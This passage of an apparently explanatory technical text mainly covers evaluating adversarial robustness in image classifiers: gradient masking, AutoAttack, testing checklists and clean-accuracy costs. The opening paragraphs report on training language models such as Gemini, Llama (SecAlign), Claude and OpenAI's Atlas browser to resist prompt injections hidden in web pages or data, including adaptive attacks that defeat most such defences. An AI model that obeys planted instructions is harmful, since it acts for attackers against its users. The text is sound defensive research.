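The average success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Beam Search, which produces strings of random-looking tokens, almost stopped working. The other two attacks, which use natural language, remained effective, and TAP still succeeded nearly every time with the unfamiliar tool. On a set of old attacks that Google had prepared against Gemini 2.0, success fell from 92% to 18%, so testing on those alone would have made the model look much more robust.

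The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 is a different and more capable model. Google suspects that being more capable made it harder for the model to resist natural-language attacks, perhaps because a model that follows instructions better also follows hidden ones better. Google reports no obvious loss of usefulness. Gemini 2.5 scored 1392 on a public leaderboard based on users' preferences, level with other leading models at the time, but Google gives no score for the same model without the training.

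*Meta SecAlign* (2025) addresses the confusion between instructions and data. It puts untrusted text in a separate, marked part of the prompt and trains Llama models to prefer responses to the user's request over responses to instructions hidden in that text. Meta published the weights and reported low attack success with little loss of usefulness. Later that year, however, *The Attacker Moves Second* tested twelve defences, including this model, with attacks designed for each one, and reported success rates above 90% against most of them.

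Laboratories have since begun to routinely train their products this way. In November 2025, Anthropic described rewarding Claude during reinforcement learning for resisting instructions planted in simulated web pages. It reported that about 1% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser with additional safeguards, and said that even this rate was a meaningful risk. A month later, OpenAI said that it repeatedly uses an AI attacker to search for new injections against its Atlas browser, then trains the browser's model against those that work.

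## Checking that the robustness is real

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper limit on the true value, because the attack may miss adversarial examples. One common reason is gradient masking, which Li and colleagues found in some TRADES networks. PGD then follows a misleading gradient and fails to find adversarial examples that another search method may find easily.

### How gradients become uninformative

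Extreme confidence alone can make the computed gradient zero. Suppose the correct label's score leads every other score by 110. Each wrong label has a probability of about $e^{-110}$, or $10^{-48}$, which is too small for standard 32-bit arithmetic to represent. The computer rounds it to zero, so the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is also zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing all the scores by 10 leaves the predicted label unchanged but cuts the lead to 11, which makes the gradient usable again. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network. Almost every entry of the network's gradient was zero, and rescaling the scores made PGD far more effective.

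Other defences break the gradient by design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this obfuscation and describe three kinds, each of which an attacker can get around:

- **Shattered gradients** arise when a step such as rounding has no useful slope. The attacker runs the real step when computing the prediction but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
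- **Stochastic gradients** arise when the defence makes random changes at test time, so one gradient describes only one random draw. The attacker averages the gradient over many draws.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** arise when the defence puts the input through a long chain of computations. The attacker rewrites the problem to avoid the chain, or approximates it as above.

### The 2018 re-tests

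Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference that had all reported results against attackers with full knowledge of the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The four that used CIFAR-10 fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Zhang and colleagues seem to be mistaken in listing a fifth CIFAR-10 model, with 15% accuracy, as another case of gradient masking. Its developers had claimed only 16%, at about half the budget, and Athalye and colleagues found no obfuscated gradients in it.

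Thermometer encoding shows how misleading the original tests could be. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change in brightness usually doesn't change the row, so the slope is zero. The developers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues attacked the network using a smooth approximation of the encoding and reduced this to 30%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which has no encoding, reaches 47%. Athalye and colleagues suggest that training against a weak attack had left the network with the encoding unprepared for a stronger one.

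There was already a warning sign in the original results. Adversarial examples made on a different model lowered accuracy to 67%, even though direct attacks, which use more information, lowered it only to 80%.

Another defence switched off units at random, and its developers had tested it with a single gradient step. A longer attack that averaged ten gradients at every step reduced its accuracy to zero. The two defences that did not obfuscate their gradients were both forms of adversarial training.

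### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to give reliable results without any tuning by the tester. It combines four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail:

1. **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that maximises cross-entropy and chooses its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress slows, and returns to the best point so far. It catches models that seem robust only because the tester chose a poor step size.
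2. **APGD-DLR** uses the same search with a different loss and aims at nine wrong labels in turn. It catches models whose extreme confidence hides the cross-entropy gradient.
3. **FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. It uses gradients of the scores instead of the loss, so it still works on some models with masked gradients.
4. **Square Attack** makes random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 tries. It catches models whose gradients are useless, because it does not use any.

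The basic form of the DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the correct label's score, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged, so inflated scores can't hide the gradient as they can with cross-entropy.

The table shows why one attack isn't enough. It gives the accuracy, in percent, of four published CIFAR-10 networks under each part of AutoAttack:

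| Network | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Developers' figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.92 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 | 56.43 |
| Neural level sets | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Replacement for cross-entropy | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

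The third network appears highly robust under APGD-CE but has no robustness under APGD-DLR. The last network keeps only the largest activations in a layer, which makes its output change abruptly as the input changes. FAB found no adversarial examples for it, but Square Attack found many. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack more tries and ten restarts, accuracy on a sample of 500 images fell to 8.0%, so even the 18.50% accuracy measured under the combined attacks was too high.

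AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of 49 models without random components. The difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. AutoAttack can also come very close to the true value. For one network trained with CROWN-IBP to recognise handwritten digits, it measured a robust accuracy of 93.96%, and a certificate proves that the true value is at least 93.32%.

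#### The same model under two tests

Zhang and colleagues reported 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD for the TRADES network in the table. Both papers give the same clean accuracy (84.92%) and budget (0.031). Using 1,000 steps instead of 20 lowered the figure by only 0.18 points, to 56.43%. AutoAttack lowered it by a further 3.35 points, to 53.08%. PGD had stopped improving long before finding all the adversarial examples, so adding steps could not reveal how much the original figure overstated the network's robustness.

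This gap matters when a developer compares methods. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, added a small module to an adversarially trained ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the module raised accuracy by 9.5 points under both 20-step and 100-step PGD, but by only 3.0 points under AutoAttack. Two older modules in the same comparison, CAS and CIFS, raised accuracy under PGD and slightly lowered it under AutoAttack.

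The pattern also holds for larger images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), AutoAttack accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points below 100-step PGD accuracy for eleven ImageNet models. Because the gap varies, the two tests can rank models differently. One model was 2.4 points ahead of another under PGD but 0.7 points behind it under AutoAttack.

#### RobustBench

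RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores robust image classifiers with AutoAttack. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), it covers 98 CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, as well as smaller groups of models for an ℓ2 budget, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It also records each model's clean accuracy and whether its developers used extra training data. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the leaderboard shows the best known robust accuracy beside the AutoAttack figure, which is useful when another attack has been more effective than AutoAttack.

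A full AutoAttack run can be slow. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, counted close to 6,700 forward and backward passes per image for the most robust CIFAR-10 networks. Some researchers therefore use a reduced version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB and uses a quarter of the test images, and reports accuracies about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's. Such figures are fine for comparing models within one paper, but not for ranking them on the leaderboard.

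### A test procedure

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, compiled a longer list of checks from evaluations that had gone wrong. A developer can do the most important ones in this order:

1. **Match the budget.** Attack the model with the norm and budget that it is meant to withstand, and check that every altered image stays within the limit. The attack should search inside the allowed region. Shirian and colleagues found that this preserved up to 88 percentage points more of an ℓ1 attack's success than trimming a finished perturbation to fit. *Sign of a fault:* some perturbations exceed the limit, or the attack works much better when it searches within the limit.
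2. **Add steps and restarts.** Double the number of steps until accuracy stops falling, and try at least ten random starting points. At 8/255, most attacks that use gradients converge within 100 to 1,000 steps. *Sign of a fault:* accuracy keeps falling, or a one-step attack does better than a multi-step one, which has probably got stuck.
3. **Attack without gradients.** Use Square Attack, or the slower Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted label. Also try 100,000 or more random perturbations of some images. *Sign of a fault:* any of these attacks often succeeds on images where the gradient attack failed.
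4. **Transfer attacks from other models.** Make adversarial examples on a similar model without the defence, and on a strong adversarially trained one. *Sign of a fault:* the transferred examples work better than direct attacks, as they did against thermometer encoding.
5. **Design an attack for this defence.** Work out why the standard attacks might fail, then change the loss, approximate any step that blocks the gradient, or average over randomness. *Sign of a fault:* accuracy drops clearly below its level in the earlier tests.
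6. **Raise the budget until the model must fail.** With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain grey, so accuracy on ten equally common classes can't exceed 10%. With no limit, it should reach zero. *Sign of a fault:* accuracy stays above these levels, or rises at any point as the budget grows.

The larger TRADES network trained with $1/\lambda = 1$ gives a healthy result on the fourth test, because the attack with the most information lowered its accuracy the most. Zhang and colleagues measured 49.14% accuracy under direct PGD, 70.14% under attacks transferred from an adversarially trained network and 87.60% under attacks transferred from an ordinary one.

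Passing the random test is weak evidence of robustness. If one perturbation in a billion fools the model, a million random tries have less than a 0.1% chance of finding one. There is also no agreed limit on how much better an attack without gradients may do than one with them. Li and colleagues used eight points for their TRADES runs, while *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, uses a threshold of 0.15 for the difference between attacks with and without access to the model.

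The final figure should be the share of images a model classifies correctly under every attack, not its lowest accuracy under any single attack. Suppose a model classifies all clean images correctly and each of two attacks reduces its accuracy to 60%. If the two attacks never succeed on the same image, the model classifies only 20% of the images correctly under both.

The fifth test is the hardest to do well. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes successful attacks on thirteen defences whose developers had already tested them with attacks of their own design. The method was to read each defence's paper for possible remaining weaknesses and design an attack to exploit them, which is difficult to automate. Many language-model defences that stop known attacks have likewise failed in tests against attacks designed specifically for them.

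### Where AutoAttack is not enough

#### Defences that are random or change the input

The standard version of AutoAttack is unsuitable for randomised models, which can give different answers for the same image. Croce and Hein modified it for these models by averaging 20 gradients at each step. They also left out FAB, because its perturbations end so close to the decision boundary that slight randomness can undo them. One randomised classifier's robust accuracy fell from a reported 47.6% to 9.92%. Square Attack alone left it at 79.32%, while APGD-CE reduced it to 11.69%. Attacks without gradients often do badly against randomness, so the third test may not reveal the problem. Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random choices first. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty.

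Defences that adapt to each input cause a different problem. PixelDefend uses a generative model to replace each image with a more probable one nearby before classifying it. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy for an otherwise ordinary classifier and dismissed an attack on the whole system as impractical, partly because the gradients vanish. Athalye and colleagues approximated the gradients and reduced accuracy to 9%. Their approximation succeeded only 45% of the time against Defense-GAN, a similar method for handwritten digits. In both cases, a person had to study the defence and choose the approximation, which AutoAttack's fixed settings don't allow for.

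#### Other norms and budgets

Scionis and colleagues tested whether other attacks could improve on AutoAttack. They combined several methods that search for the smallest successful perturbation, allowed 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, and tested 13 models that they had not used to choose the combination. With the usual ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack was stronger by 0.2 points on average. The new combination was stronger by an average of 1.5 points with ℓ2 budgets and 0.6 points with ℓ1 budgets. For one ImageNet model with an ℓ2 budget, it lowered accuracy to 15.5%, compared with 20.3% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack therefore seems close to the limit of current methods for ℓ∞, the norm that researchers use most, but less so for ℓ2 and ℓ1. The new combination can't replace AutoAttack because it contains no attacks that work without gradients.

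Scionis and colleagues also tested ℓ0 budgets, which limit how many values may change and are not covered by AutoAttack. A good result for one norm did not predict good results for the others. One CIFAR-10 network kept 66.5% accuracy with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but only 7.8% with an ℓ1 budget of 12. Rankings also depended on the size of the budget. As the ℓ2 budget varied, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places.

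Measuring accuracy at many budgets avoids relying on a single one and can save time. If a new model does worse at every budget after a short test than an existing model did after the full test, the developer can reject the new model without testing it further, because more attacks can only lower its measured accuracy.

#### Patches and natural corruption

AutoAttack does not test patches, rotations or natural corruption. The developer needs a separate attack for patches and should try it in different places on the image. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing rotations and shifts by brute force, which gradient masking can't affect. The developer can test natural corruption by measuring accuracy on blurred, compressed and increasingly noisy images, but the model should not be trained on the same changes if the aim is to show general robustness.

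## How much clean accuracy is lost

Papers on robust training usually compare a new model with earlier robust ones, so readers can't tell how much accuracy on ordinary images was lost. *VanillaBench*, which Niklas Bunzel published in July 2026, compares 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard with normally trained models of the same or a similar architecture. The robust models are on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images, depending on the dataset and the attack budget.

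### Choosing the vanilla model

The apparent loss depends heavily on the vanilla model used for comparison. Bunzel took the best and median accuracy for each dataset from Papers with Code, a public collection of published results. For 184 of the robust models, Bunzel also found the accuracy of a vanilla model with a matching architecture. The last three columns give the average gaps in percentage points:

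| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Mean clean (%) | Mean AutoAttack (%) | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to matching architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 |

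The gap in clean accuracy between a robust model and the best vanilla model also reflects other differences, such as a newer architecture or more training data. The best ImageNet model, CoCa, reaches 91.00% after training on billions of images, mostly from the web. A developer who trains only on ImageNet would fall short of that figure even without trying to make the model robust. *VanillaBench* also lists the best accuracy without extra data, but that figure is 91.00% too, apparently because the filter failed to exclude CoCa.

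On ImageNet, the median is much easier to match than the best model, because the 105 published results range from 38.1% to 91.0%. The lowest come from models that saw only one or a few examples of each class. On CIFAR-10, the median is 98.90% and the best is 99.50%, so it hardly matters which one the developer uses. Bunzel also compared each robust model with the best vanilla model available by the year the robust model came out. This changed the average gaps by at most 0.12 points, because vanilla models were already close to their current accuracy when most of the robust models appeared.

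Comparing a robust model with a normally trained model of the same architecture gives the best estimate of how much robust training itself reduces accuracy. This is the right comparison for a developer who has already chosen a network. If a developer could use any available model, the accuracy they would give up is the gap between the robust model and the most accurate one available.

### Weaknesses in the comparison

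In 94 of the 184 matches, Bunzel used a related architecture because nobody had published a vanilla result for the exact one. For example, many leading robust models use the very large WideResNet-70-16. *VanillaBench* compares them with the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which reaches 95.34% on CIFAR-10. WideResNet-28-10, which is also smaller, reaches 96.0%, so 95.34% probably underestimates the vanilla accuracy of WideResNet-70-16.

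If only exact matches are counted, the average loss is 7.92 points for CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, 4.04 for CIFAR-10 with the ℓ2 budget and 13.96 for CIFAR-100. The ImageNet figure stays at 8.52. The CIFAR-100 estimate is the least certain, because only 10 of the 38 models have exact matches. One ℓ2 model appears 0.40 points more accurate than its vanilla counterpart, but only because it is compared with a related architecture. Every ℓ2 model with an exact match is at least 0.84 points less accurate than its counterpart.

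Differences in training may hide part of the loss. For many ImageNet architectures, Bunzel used vanilla models trained with the original recipes, although improved recipes have produced more accurate versions. The best robust CIFAR-10 models also learned from tens or hundreds of millions of generated images, which the vanilla models did not have.

The averages cover very different kinds of model, none later than 2024. According to RobustBench, four of the 98 CIFAR-10 models with the ℓ∞ budget have less than 1.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, so their developers gave up clean accuracy and gained almost no robustness. Another, trained for a provable guarantee of robustness, has only 44.73% clean accuracy. The leaderboard also excludes defences that make random choices or run a search for each input. Some figure captions in *VanillaBench* contradict its tables. According to one caption, no robust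 CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the ten most robust average 93.65%.

### The most robust models

Newer robust models tend to be more accurate on clean images too. On ImageNet, mean clean accuracy rose from 62.56% for robust models published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, the ten most robust models are on average 5.85 points below the best vanilla model, about half the average gap for all 98 models. Progress on CIFAR-100 has been slower, and the ten most robust models are still 21.21 points behind.

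The CIFAR-10 model that *VanillaBench* lists as most robust has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. It includes a step from *MeanSparse* (2024) that suppresses small variations in the internal features of an adversarially trained network. RobustBench now ranks the model second, because an attack that approximates the gradient of the added step lowers its accuracy to 73.10%. The same network without the step ranks first, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under attack. RobustBench shows the same pattern on CIFAR-100, where the model with the step fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, just below the 42.66% of the network without it. The step therefore seems to have interfered with AutoAttack more than it made the models robust.

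Some other leading entries combine a robust network with a more accurate one. MixedNUTS, for example, has 83.08% clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 41.80% accuracy under attack, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the top entry. That is a good tradeoff for a developer who can run two networks, but it is little help in estimating how much clean accuracy a single network loses through adversarial training.

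The leaderboard also lacks some newer results. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues reported 95.76% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 74.97% under AutoAttack in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, both higher than the top entry's. On CIFAR-100, their model reached 82.45% and 44.07%. They trained large vision transformers with TRADES, mostly on generated images. On clean images, their CIFAR-10 model is more accurate than the vanilla WideResNet-28-10 listed on RobustBench (94.78%), but 3.74 points less accurate than the best vanilla model. To measure how much clean accuracy was lost to adversarial training, one would have to train the same transformer on the same images without attacks.

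### How common attacks must be

As with the TRADES penalty, whether the loss is worthwhile depends partly on how often attacks happen. Let $\Delta$ be the clean accuracy lost, $R$ the robust model's accuracy under attack and $V$ the vanilla model's. If a share $q$ of inputs is attacked, the robust model is right more often when

$$q > \frac{\Delta}{\Delta + R - V}.$$

The 2019 TRADES network has 84.92% clean accuracy and 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack. The vanilla network of Zhang and colleagues has 95.29% clean accuracy, 10.37 points more. If the vanilla network fails on every attacked image, the two networks are equally accurate overall when $10.37/(10.37+53.08)$, or about 16%, of the images are attacked. If 100 of 1,000 images are attacked, the vanilla network would get about 858 right and the TRADES network about 817. If 200 are attacked, the vanilla network would get about 762 right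 and the TRADES network about 786.

The table applies the same formula to newer models and compares them with the best vanilla model for each dataset:

| Robust model | Clean (%) | AutoAttack or best known attack (%) | Vanilla clean (%) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 84.92 | 53.08 | 95.29 | 16% |
| Top of RobustBench, CIFAR-10 | 93.68 | 73.71 | 99.50 | 7% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 95.76 | 74.97 | 99.50 | 5% |
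| Top of RobustBench, CIFAR-100 | 75.22 | 42.66 | 96.08 | 33% |
| Most robust in *VanillaBench*, ImageNet | 78.80 | 62.12 | 91.00 | 16% |

The ImageNet model also includes the *MeanSparse* step, so its accuracy under attack may be too high and its break-even share too low.

The 16% break-even share for the TRADES network holds only if all errors are equally harmful. Few systems face attacks on that many of their inputs, but attackers tend to choose cases where an error does more harm, such as a fraudulent payment or a forbidden upload. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share falls to about 2%.

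An attacker who needs only one success can also keep trying. AutoAttack fails against the TRADES network on 53.08% of images, so an attacker who tries five random images has about a 96% chance that the network gets at least one wrong. If one success is enough to cause serious harm, the robust network would mostly delay that harm, and the developer would also need to limit the number of attempts.

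The break-even share is higher when attackers are weaker, because a real attacker without full access to the model may sometimes fail even against a vanilla network. If the vanilla network kept 30% accuracy under real attacks and the robust one kept 53.08%, the break-even share would be 31%. Attacks may also use less than the full budget. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) therefore proposes averaging accuracy over all budgets from zero to the maximum, which is useful when two models have similar clean and robust accuracies but differ at intermediate budgets.

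Images can be corrupted even when nobody has attacked them. The documentation for *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, gives an example with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in heavy artificial fog. A network with standard training classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three networks trained to withstand ℓ∞ changes classified only 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. However, adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of corruption.

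### Unequal losses across classes

An average can also hide large losses in particular classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared a vanilla ResNet-18 with a PGD-trained one on CIFAR-10, which has the same number of images in every class. The last column applies the break-even formula to each class separately:

| Class | Clean, vanilla (%) | Clean, robust (%) | PGD, robust (%) | Break-even share |
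|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7 | 65.2 | 17.3 | 58% |
| Dog | 90.0 | 73.1 | 33.6 | 33% |
| Car | 98.2 | 93.9 | 65.7 | 6% |
| Ship | 96.5 | 93.6 | 59.2 | 5% |

The classes that were already hardest lost the most clean accuracy and gained the least robustness. For cats, the robust network is right more often than the normally trained one only if more than half of the images are attacked. Xu and colleagues found similar differences between classes with another architecture, another dataset and ℓ2 attacks.

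They also showed that the inequality between classes can grow even when average accuracy barely changes. In their simple two-dimensional example, one class is more spread out than the other. The best ordinary classifier gets about 1.1% of the spread-out class and 0.8% of the compact class wrong. The best robust classifier for a budget of 0.5 gets about 1.5% and 0.5% wrong, because the boundary moves towards the spread-out class. Similarly, a system that reads road signs could have good overall accuracy but frequently misread one important sign.

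Many researchers have tried to even out these losses across classes. According to *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), some methods change the weight or attack budget for each class, while others focus training on the worst-performing class. *GF-Score* (2026) instead measures the differences in a finished model, without retraining or attacking it. It cites earlier work in which robust accuracy varied by more than 30 points between classes. Developers should at least report clean and robust accuracy for each class.

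### Fine-tuned models

Many developers fine-tune a model that someone else has trained instead of training one from scratch. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) examined 231 fine-tuned vision transformers. They fine-tuned without attacks and tested the models with PGD throughout. On Caltech256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, robust accuracy rose to about 25% after some 400 weight updates, then fell to about 10% while clean accuracy kept rising to about 90%.

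The perturbation budget in these tests was only 1/255, so even the peak of 25% offers little protection, and stopping early can't replace adversarial training. The decline was most gradual on CIFAR-10, whose classes all appear in the original training data, and steeper on tasks such as telling 200 bird species apart.

Li and colleagues conclude that the best fine-tuning method depends on how complex the task is. They scored seven methods by the area under a curve showing each method's best combinations of clean and robust accuracy. BitFit, which changes only the constants added in each layer, was clearly best on the two simplest datasets. Compacter, which inserts small trainable modules, led by only 0.01 on each of the other three. BitFit therefore looks like a reasonable first choice for all five.

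Accuracy on images in an unfamiliar style, such as sketches instead of photographs, mostly rose and fell with ordinary accuracy. For models that combine images and text, however, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues argue in *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) that existing fine-tuning methods can preserve at most two of three properties: ordinary accuracy, accuracy on unfamiliar data and adversarial robustness.

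Adversarial fine-tuning of an ordinary model can also fail. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* reports that using the full 8/255 perturbation budget from the start mostly failed and that even small budgets could lead to poor results, but that gradually increasing the budget preserved performance. A developer who starts from an ordinary model may therefore lose more accuracy than one would expect from the leaderboard.

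### Robots

Losing a few points of accuracy can make a robot unusable. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained 456 models for three tasks. In the first, a network steered a simulated car using camera images. Most of the networks trained without adversarial training completed all 200 runs in summer and winter conditions without leaving the road, but no network trained with a large attack budget could drive safely. Adversarial training also made driving worse in autumn conditions, which were missing from the training data.

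The second task was to steer a small robot using laser scans, with a guarantee that it would never drive into an obstacle ahead. The largest network chose the right command 85.2% of the time without the guarantee, 78.7% with its mildest version and 53.9% with its strictest. Earlier tests on the physical robot had suggested that it needed at least 80% accuracy.

In the third task, a network recognised hand gestures that switch a robot on and off. Lechner and colleagues measured clean accuracy on new images that resembled real use, and robust accuracy on held-out images from the original dataset, using a multi-step attack with a budget of 8/255:

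| Network | Training budget | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 93.5 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 1/255 | 86.1 | 18.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 2/255 | 76.0 | 55.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 4/255 | 68.6 | 77.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 8/255 | 51.8 | 60.7 |
| ViT-Large | None | 85.9 | 20.8 |
| ViT-Large, with weight perturbation | 8/255 | 88.9 | 89.7 |

At the largest budget, some networks seem to have learned almost nothing. ResNet-101 had 41.7% clean accuracy, about what it would get by predicting "idle" for every image. Its robust accuracy of 43.9% is also close to the share of "idle" images in the original data, so it is not a useful measure of robustness.

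Lechner and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy still outweighed the added robustness in all three tasks. The exception in the table is ViT-Large, a vision transformer with 304 million parameters, which lost no clean accuracy when they combined adversarial training with weight perturbation. However, it was less accurate on clean images than the much smaller standard ResNet-50. AutoAttack might also have found more failures than the attack they used.

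## Why accuracy is lost and what reduces the loss

Researchers disagree about whether robust training has to lower clean accuracy. Some argue that ordinary classifiers get part of their accuracy from information an attacker can easily reverse, so a robust classifier can't rely on it. Others argue that classifiers can be both accurate and robust on common image sets, but that current methods have too little data to find them. If the second group is right, better methods and more data should reduce the loss of accuracy.

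### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Each input has a label $y$ of +1 or −1. One strong feature equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ weak features is a random number with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

Suppose $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label. The average then has a mean of $-0.03y$, and its sign is right only about 0.1% of the time. The same attack barely changes the strong feature, so a classifier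 that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this trade-off. A classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has robust accuracy of at most $19\delta$ when the attacker's budget is $2\eta$ or more. For example, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy has at most 76%.

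A classifier with 99% clean accuracy is wrong on only 1% of inputs. The strong feature is wrong on 5%, so the classifier must follow the weak features on at least four-fifths of those. When the strong feature is right, the attack makes the weak features point the other way, so the inputs look just like the ones where the strong feature is wrong. The classifier again follows the weak features at least four-fifths of the time, but now they are wrong. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of the 95%, or 19% of all inputs. More training data would not help, because the conflict between clean accuracy and accuracy under attack comes from the task itself.

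The earlier example from Zhang and colleagues, in which the correct label switches every $\varepsilon$, leads to a similar conclusion. A classifier that always gives the same answer has half the robust error of a perfectly accurate one. TRADES moves from the accurate classifier toward the constant one as the weight on its penalty grows.

However, this example depends on an odd feature of the definition of robust error. Moving an input by $\varepsilon$ takes it to a point where the correct label is different. The accurate classifier labels that point correctly, but this counts as an error because its answer differs from the original label. The example is therefore relevant to photographs only if an allowed perturbation can change what a photograph shows.

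### How far apart real classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether images from different classes are close enough to cause such conflicts. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. The table gives the smallest distances they found, leaving out a few duplicate or very noisy images in the last two datasets:

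| Dataset | From test to training images | Between training images | Twice the attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.01 |

The allowed regions around two images can overlap only if the images are within twice the budget of each other. None of these pairs are that close. On MNIST, this would still be true at the more common budget of 0.3.

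Yang and colleagues then proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever different classes are at least $2r$ apart. This classifier measures the distance from an input to every class and picks the nearest. An unaltered input is at distance zero from its own class and at least $2r$ from any other. A perturbation of size $r$ can change each distance by at most $r$, so no other class can become closer than the correct one. On CIFAR-10, $r$ would be about 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on perturbation size.

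The proof assumes that the classifier has access to every image in each class. A developer has only a sample, and a new photograph of a cat may be closer to some dog in that sample than to any cat. The proof shows that these datasets do not force a trade-off, but it gives no method for training a network without one.

Yang and colleagues also argue that the task constructed by Tsipras and colleagues is unrealistic, because its classes overlap and the attacker's budget is as large as the distance between the two class averages. But Tsipras and colleagues had already pointed out that networks may rely on fragile features even when a perfect classifier exists, in which case robust training would still lower their accuracy.

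### Learning from too few examples

The loss could also come from limited training data. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of clean test images. The gap was 16 percentage points, compared with 6 for ordinary training. Under attack, the PGD-trained network's gap was 50 points. The network could clearly fit the training set, although large networks can also do so by memorising it.

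If the problem is poor generalisation, standard remedies should help. Yang and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random units during training. On SVHN, it raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.85% to 94.10% and its accuracy under ten-step PGD from 54.37% to 62.41%. An ordinary network with dropout had 96.66% clean accuracy, so a loss of about 2.6 points remained. Dropout helped less on CIFAR-10, where it raised the clean accuracy of PGD training by 1.7 points but slightly lowered accuracy under attack.

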